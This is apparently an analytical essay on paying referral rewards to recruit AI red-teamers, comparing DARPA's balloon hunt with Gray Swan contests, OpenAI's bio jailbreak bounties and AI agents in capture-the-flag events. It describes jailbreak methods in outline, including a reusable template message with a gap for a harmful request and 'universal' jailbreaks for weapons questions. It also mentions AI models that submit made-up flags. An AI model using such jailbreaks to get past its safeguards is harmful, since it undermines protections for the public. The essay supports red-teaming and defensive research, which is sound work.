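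AI companies have also rewarded referrals to attract customers. Under Anthropic's *Claude 4 Invite Sweepstakes Official Rules* (2025), participants earned one entry in a draw for each new user who signed up through their link and sent at least one message, up to 100 entries. The sweepstakes did not require anyone to test the AI. Without a direct precedent, the best guide to whether referral rewards would work for AI testing is how closely it resembles the balloon hunt.

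### Five conditions compared

| | Balloon hunt | AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can find the answer | People near one of ten places | Any skilled tester for many flaws, but speakers of a language, members of a group or specialists for others |
| Checking a find | Quick, because DARPA knew the locations | Quick for a forbidden action, slow for bias or deception |
| Repeated finds | A few per balloon, useful as confirmation | Very common |
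| Time | Under nine hours | Weeks, or no deadline |
| Passing finds on | Harmless, except to the team's chances | Dangerous for some flaws |

Only people nearby could see the balloon in Katy, Texas, but red-teamers can test the same chatbot from different cities. For many flaws, an organiser therefore needs skilled people, wherever they are. Local knowledge matters for recognising some failures, such as dangerous medical advice in Hausa or a picture that insults a religious minority.

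Slow checking also makes recruiting less attractive. If judges may disagree about how serious a biased answer is, a recruiter can't know in advance what a recruit's finding will be worth.

Repeated finds are a bigger problem in red-teaming than in the balloon hunt because one method can break many systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues) describes a reusable message with a gap for the harmful request. It made Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58 per cent of the tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B in 33 per cent. According to *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), 15 to 50 per cent of attacks also work on other models. If an organiser paid a referral reward for every success, somebody could recruit ten friends, give them all the same message and collect ten rewards for one discovery.

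AI testing is also less urgent. At the pace of the Langley Castle contest, a chain of three referrals takes about 20 days, which is fast enough for a permanent bounty but too slow for a company that plans to release a model in a fortnight. An organiser with plenty of time needs recruiters less, because it can advertise, see who comes and advertise again somewhere else.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Gray Swan's rules for the 2025 contest told entrants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after it ended. Gray Swan also told entrants in its DEF CON contest that August not to share the contest's unlisted web address. A referral reward would have paid them to share it.

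### The people an open call misses

The case for referral rewards is strongest when organisers don't know the people they need. An announcement on a website for hackers or data scientists mostly reaches people in those fields. A red-teamer in London may not know any Hausa speakers, but may know a nurse who works with one. A recursive reward would pay both the red-teamer and the nurse for passing the message on.

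Organisers say they want a more varied crowd. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* claims that its 23,000 members find attacks that a company's own staff would miss, partly because of their different languages and cultures. That is advertising, but participants in the WeAudit study also noticed more when they asked about places they had lived. In October 2026 the company relaunched its contest site, which Gray Swan's *Latest News* says makes red-teaming more accessible to people of all backgrounds. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) reports that the new site offers $300,000 in prizes.

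Inexperienced people can do well in these contests. Learn Prompting says that many winners of its first HackAPrompt contest had never done any red-teaming before. It said this while trying to attract entrants, and a list of winners doesn't show how the average beginner did. But if skill is hard to spot beforehand, asking experts to nominate testers will miss some of the best.

In a 2020 review, Rutherford and colleagues, veterans of the balloon hunt, argued more broadly for testing AI in public and called for a decade of open challenges about it. They compare new technology with drugs, which companies test mostly before release. Software's effects depend more on how large numbers of people use it together, so a small trial can miss them. Software companies therefore keep testing after release, for instance with bounties. Rutherford and colleagues expect critics to call open challenges reckless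 experiments on society, and answer that companies already run such experiments when they release products worldwide after a few focus groups.

They recommend challenges with loose aims, no entry fee, a prestigious sponsor and public results. They also want organisers to accept failure, because a failed attempt may reveal an unexpected side effect. The 2025 agent contest had government sponsors and open entry, but its 44 listed tasks left little room for surprises. OpenAI's search for unknown flaws in gpt-oss had looser aims, but it ran on Kaggle, which Rutherford and colleagues had described as suited to small improvements on working solutions.

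Their main evidence is that the earlier contests exposed false reports and sabotage before these became familiar problems online. They believe this left society better prepared, but they give no example of a company that changed its defences as a result. They also call for open challenges in general, and don't say that AI challenges should pay recruiters. Publishing the results would be unwise for some of the flaws companies now look for.

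Another drawback of referral chains for audits is that the testers may be too similar to one another. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gives bad advice to Hausa speakers. If most of the testers are friends of one nurse, they may live in the same city and ask similar questions. Their reports can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is among Hausa speakers as a whole. Auditors also need to hear from people who find nothing wrong, so they should pay recruiters for each recruit who completes the tests, rather than for each flaw found.

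### What it costs to recruit a rival

Suppose a contest pays $5,000 for first place and $3,000 for second, and Ann expects to win. She knows Ben, who is better than she is. If she tells him about the contest, he will come first and she will come second, which costs her $2,000. A referral reward of 30 per cent of Ben's prize would give her only $1,500, so she does better by keeping quiet. The reward would have to be at least 40 per cent of his prize, or $2,000, to make up for her loss.

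Ann may not be sure that Ben would beat her. Let q be the chance that he does, and suppose he comes second otherwise. With a referral share of s, Ann loses $2,000 × q on average and gains

s × ($5,000 × q + $3,000 × (1 − q))

The two are equal when s is 2q/(3 + 2q). That is 40 per cent if Ben is certain to win, but 25 per cent if he and Ann are evenly matched, because she also earns something when he comes second.

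If Ann expected to come second and there were no third prize, a recruit who took first place would cost her $3,000, and she would need 60 per cent of the recruit's prize to break even. Somebody with no hope of a prize loses nothing by recruiting, so even a small share is worth having. Low referral rewards therefore mainly discourage the leading entrants, who are probably the most likely to know other good ones.

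It also matters who pays Ann's 40 per cent. If it comes out of Ben's prize, he keeps $3,000, but he could have the full $5,000 by registering without her link. If the organiser pays it on top of the prize, first place costs $7,000. MIT's rule, which paid the finder's recruiter half as much as the finder, would have been generous enough for Ann, but Climate CoLab's 10 per cent would not.

The necessary share depends heavily on the form of the prize. The table adds three other payment rules, with Ann again recruiting Ben.

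| Payment | Example | Ann loses | Ben wins | Share Ann needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked prizes | Ben takes first place from Ann | $2,000 | $5,000 | 40% |
| Bounty of $500 a flaw | Ben reports ten flaws, two of which Ann would have reported | $1,000 | $5,000 | 20% |
| Shared pool of $15,000 | Ann has 50 of 3,000 successes, and Ben adds 50 | $4 | $246 | 1.7% |
| $300 for the first person to complete all tasks on a model | Ben finishes just before Ann | $300 | $300 | 100% |

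The 2025 agent contest combined ranked prizes, shared pools and $300 prizes for speed, so no single referral percentage would have suited every entrant. Bounties and pools are easier to combine with referral rewards than ranked prizes are, because a recruit takes less of the recruiter's potential winnings.

Under a bounty, the share Ann needs equals the fraction of Ben's paid findings that she would otherwise have reported herself. That fraction could be large if they use the same methods, but it is close to zero if Ben tests the model in a language Ann doesn't speak. Referral rewards are therefore cheapest for recruits who differ most from their recruiters, and these recruits are also the hardest for an organiser to find.

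### How company bounties work now

OpenAI runs both public and private bounties for safety flaws. In March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for ways of abusing its products that could cause real harm, including problems that aren't security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a news summary, gives a maximum payment of $7,500. To earn it, participants have to report a serious problem that others can reproduce consistently and suggest how to address it.

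According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI's public bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, which are messages that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Making a model use rude language, for example, earns nothing. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to harm and the company can take specific steps to fix it.

OpenAI pays much more for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, but only to people it has approved. It looks for a "universal" jailbreak, a single message that gets the model to answer every question in a set. The table shows how the terms have changed.

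| Opened | Models | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, or $10,000 for the first team to use several messages |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Five biological questions | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |

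The first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI invited people from a list of trusted biology red-teamers and reviewed applications from others. In July, OpenAI (2026) replaced these temporary programmes with a permanent private one and doubled the reward. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports that OpenAI also plans to quadruple its payments for critical findings in its ordinary bug bounty, but doesn't give the new amounts.

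### Vetting and secrecy

A company has good reasons to vet people before inviting them to try to get weapons advice from its model, but vetting makes recruiting less attractive. If the company accepts one applicant in ten, a recruiter's expected reward is a tenth of what it would be in an open contest. The recruiter also has to persuade a friend to fill in an application that will probably fail.

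Referral rewards and vetting are partly compatible because recruiters don't need to know any secrets. Ann, Ben and Carla can pass on a public invitation, and only Dev, who wants to do the testing, has to apply. Vetting would also solve part of the fake-identity problem, since Dev couldn't easily get an invented person approved. But he could still name a friend as his recruiter and share the reward.

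Paying recruiters could reveal that someone has found a flaw before the company has fixed it. If Carla receives $10,000 because of Dev, she learns that he has found a serious jailbreak, and she could ask him for the details. The company could delay all referral payments until it had fixed the flaw, but people have less reason to recruit anyone if they may wait a year for an uncertain payment.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined these trade-offs in a 2023 report on AI safety bounties. It recommended three kinds, in this order:

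1. An independent organisation defines dangerous abilities and pays members of the public who get a model to show one. Individual prizes could reach $1 million, with an expected total of $500,000.
2. A company asks the public for flaws and a panel judges them, with prizes of up to $10,000 and a total of about $50,000.
3. A company gives about 20 vetted people a week with its private systems, under confidentiality agreements. Prizes could reach $100,000, and the expected total is $260,000 including travel and lodging.

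The third kind costs about $13,000 per tester, while the 2025 agent contest paid about $86 in prizes per entrant. Neither figure includes staff time, and the vetted testers would get access that no open contest offers. But at $13,000 per tester, a company has to be very selective, and a referral reward that brings in hundreds of applicants could cost more in background checks than it is worth.

Rethink Priorities also worries that private bounties could hide problems. People who used to post jailbreaks on social media might submit them privately instead, so the public would see fewer examples of AI going wrong. It recommends that judges publish submissions by default and publicly explain their reasons whenever they consider one too dangerous to release.

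A 2022 OpenAI contest shows why more entrants may not help. OpenAI asked for feedback on ChatGPT, offered 20 prizes of $500 in credits for its models, and received 1,500 entries. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of them taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, although they provided more examples of known problems. The researcher blamed the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for several examples of the same flaw. A referral reward would have brought in more entries without fixing the design.

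Rethink Priorities estimates that bug bounties for ordinary software attract about one participant for every $50 of prize money. On that estimate, an organiser with an extra $10,000 could get 200 more people by raising the prizes. Spending the money on referral rewards instead makes sense only if they bring in more people than that, or people whom bigger prizes wouldn't reach. Money may not be the main attraction, though. Surveys by HackerOne have repeatedly found that its users care more about learning new skills than about money, and fewer than 1 per cent of its accounts have ever earned a cash prize.

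### When the entrant is an AI system

Whether it is worth finding one more tester also depends on what software can do alone. The clearest evidence comes from "capture the flag" competitions, in which people break into practice systems to find hidden strings of text called flags. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes a beginners' event whose organisers thought AI models weren't much help and had made no rules about them. After the event, the researchers built an AI agent that solved 20 of the challenges in under ten minutes.

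AI has changed harder competitions too. At Insomni'hack, the top team used it to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the other three, one needed eight gigabytes of data that the organisers had to hand out physically, one involved a game on a real console, and one required players to try to trick the organisers face to face. The study draws on public benchmarks and the researchers' own experience as players, but includes only three interviews, so it is better evidence of what AI can do in these events than of how players feel about it.

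A separate study by Stanford and Gray Swan, summarised in Gray Swan's news listing, found that purpose-built AI agents can outperform most human professionals at breaking into real computer systems, and cost much less. Gray Swan sells automated testing, so it has an interest in this result. Breaking into a network is also a different task from noticing that a chatbot has given someone bad legal advice.

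If AI systems enter red-teaming contests, duplicate reports will probably become more common. If each of 100 people has an independent 2 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 87 per cent. But if all 100 use the same AI system in the same way, they may succeed or fail together. The chance could then stay close to 2 per cent, and a success would give the organiser 100 copies of the same report, so recruiting the hundredth person would add almost nothing.

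AI could also make fake identities more convincing. An invented recruit who registers and does nothing looks suspicious, but an AI agent could give each one its own writing style and a history of plausible attempts. Rules that pay everyone in a successful chain are already open to some form of cheating, and AI agents could let one person run a whole recruitment tree. In 2025, Gray Swan allowed one registration per person and banned automated tools, but such rules are hard to enforce online.

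The RitzSec competition, which allowed limited use of AI, did enforce its rules, and banned about 100 teams after the event. The organisers required teams in line for prizes to explain their solutions in writing and interviewed the top teams about the hardest challenges. They also looked for made-up flags, which AI models sometimes submit and people almost never do. They treated suspiciously fast solutions only as a reason to investigate. An organiser who pays referral rewards could interview the people in successful chains in the same way, although a skilled red-teamer using a friend's name would probably pass.

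Macaulay and colleagues argue that organisers should first decide what a competition is for. If a company only wants to find flaws, it may not care whether a person or a program found them. It could run its own AI attacker first and pay the public only for flaws that attacker missed. But if an auditor wants to know how a chatbot treats Hausa speakers, a report by an AI system posing as one is worthless.

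This changes which recruits are worth paying for. Suppose an AI attacker has already found 95 of a model's 100 flaws. A red-teamer who finds 20 of the 100 at random will add one new flaw on average, while someone who finds only three, all in situations the attacker never tried, will add three. AI systems can write attacks in many languages, so even a Hausa speaker may be more useful for recognising harmful answers than for writing attacks.

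Competing against AI may also put people off. One experienced player told Macaulay and colleagues that it was very demotivating to find that dozens of others had already solved every challenge. At least one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI models during a single event in 2025. A beginner recruited by a friend is unlikely to keep competing against teams like that. A separate contest for people working without AI could help, but only if it has prizes. One competition, KalmarCTF, kept a separate scoreboard for these players but offered them no prizes, and Macaulay and colleagues expect few people to enter a division without them.

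A referral reward for AI testing would therefore have to be narrow. For example, an organiser could offer $1,000 for a confirmed flaw in any of several languages that its own tests cover badly, plus $300 for the finder's recruiter and $150 for the recruiter's recruiter. That would pay both the nurse and the red-teamer in London, and a cheat could collect at most $450 above the bounty. Such a reward would suit flaws that are safe to discuss in public, such as bad advice or stereotypes, better than jailbreaks about weapons.

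### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can also give a few outsiders access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators from independent organisations, and committed Anthropic to doing so. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

For the most dangerous flaws, embedded evaluators have clear advantages over an open call. The company knows who they are, can bind them to secrecy, and could let them test a model before anyone else uses it. The company also doesn't need recruiters to find them, because specialists in biological weapons are few enough to contact directly.

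Embedded evaluators would be less likely to notice problems that are apparent to a particular group of users, because a dozen people cannot speak every language or share the experience of everyone who uses a chatbot. They may also find it hard to be blunt with a company that controls their access. Rethink Priorities considers avoiding such conflicts of interest an advantage of bounties, and suggests that an open call could find what salaried testers miss.

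Evaluators could combine a public contest with private testing. They could run the contest on a model that is already available, judge the reports independently of the company, and then check privately whether an unreleased model has the same flaws. Recruiters could publicize the contest without needing access to the private tests.
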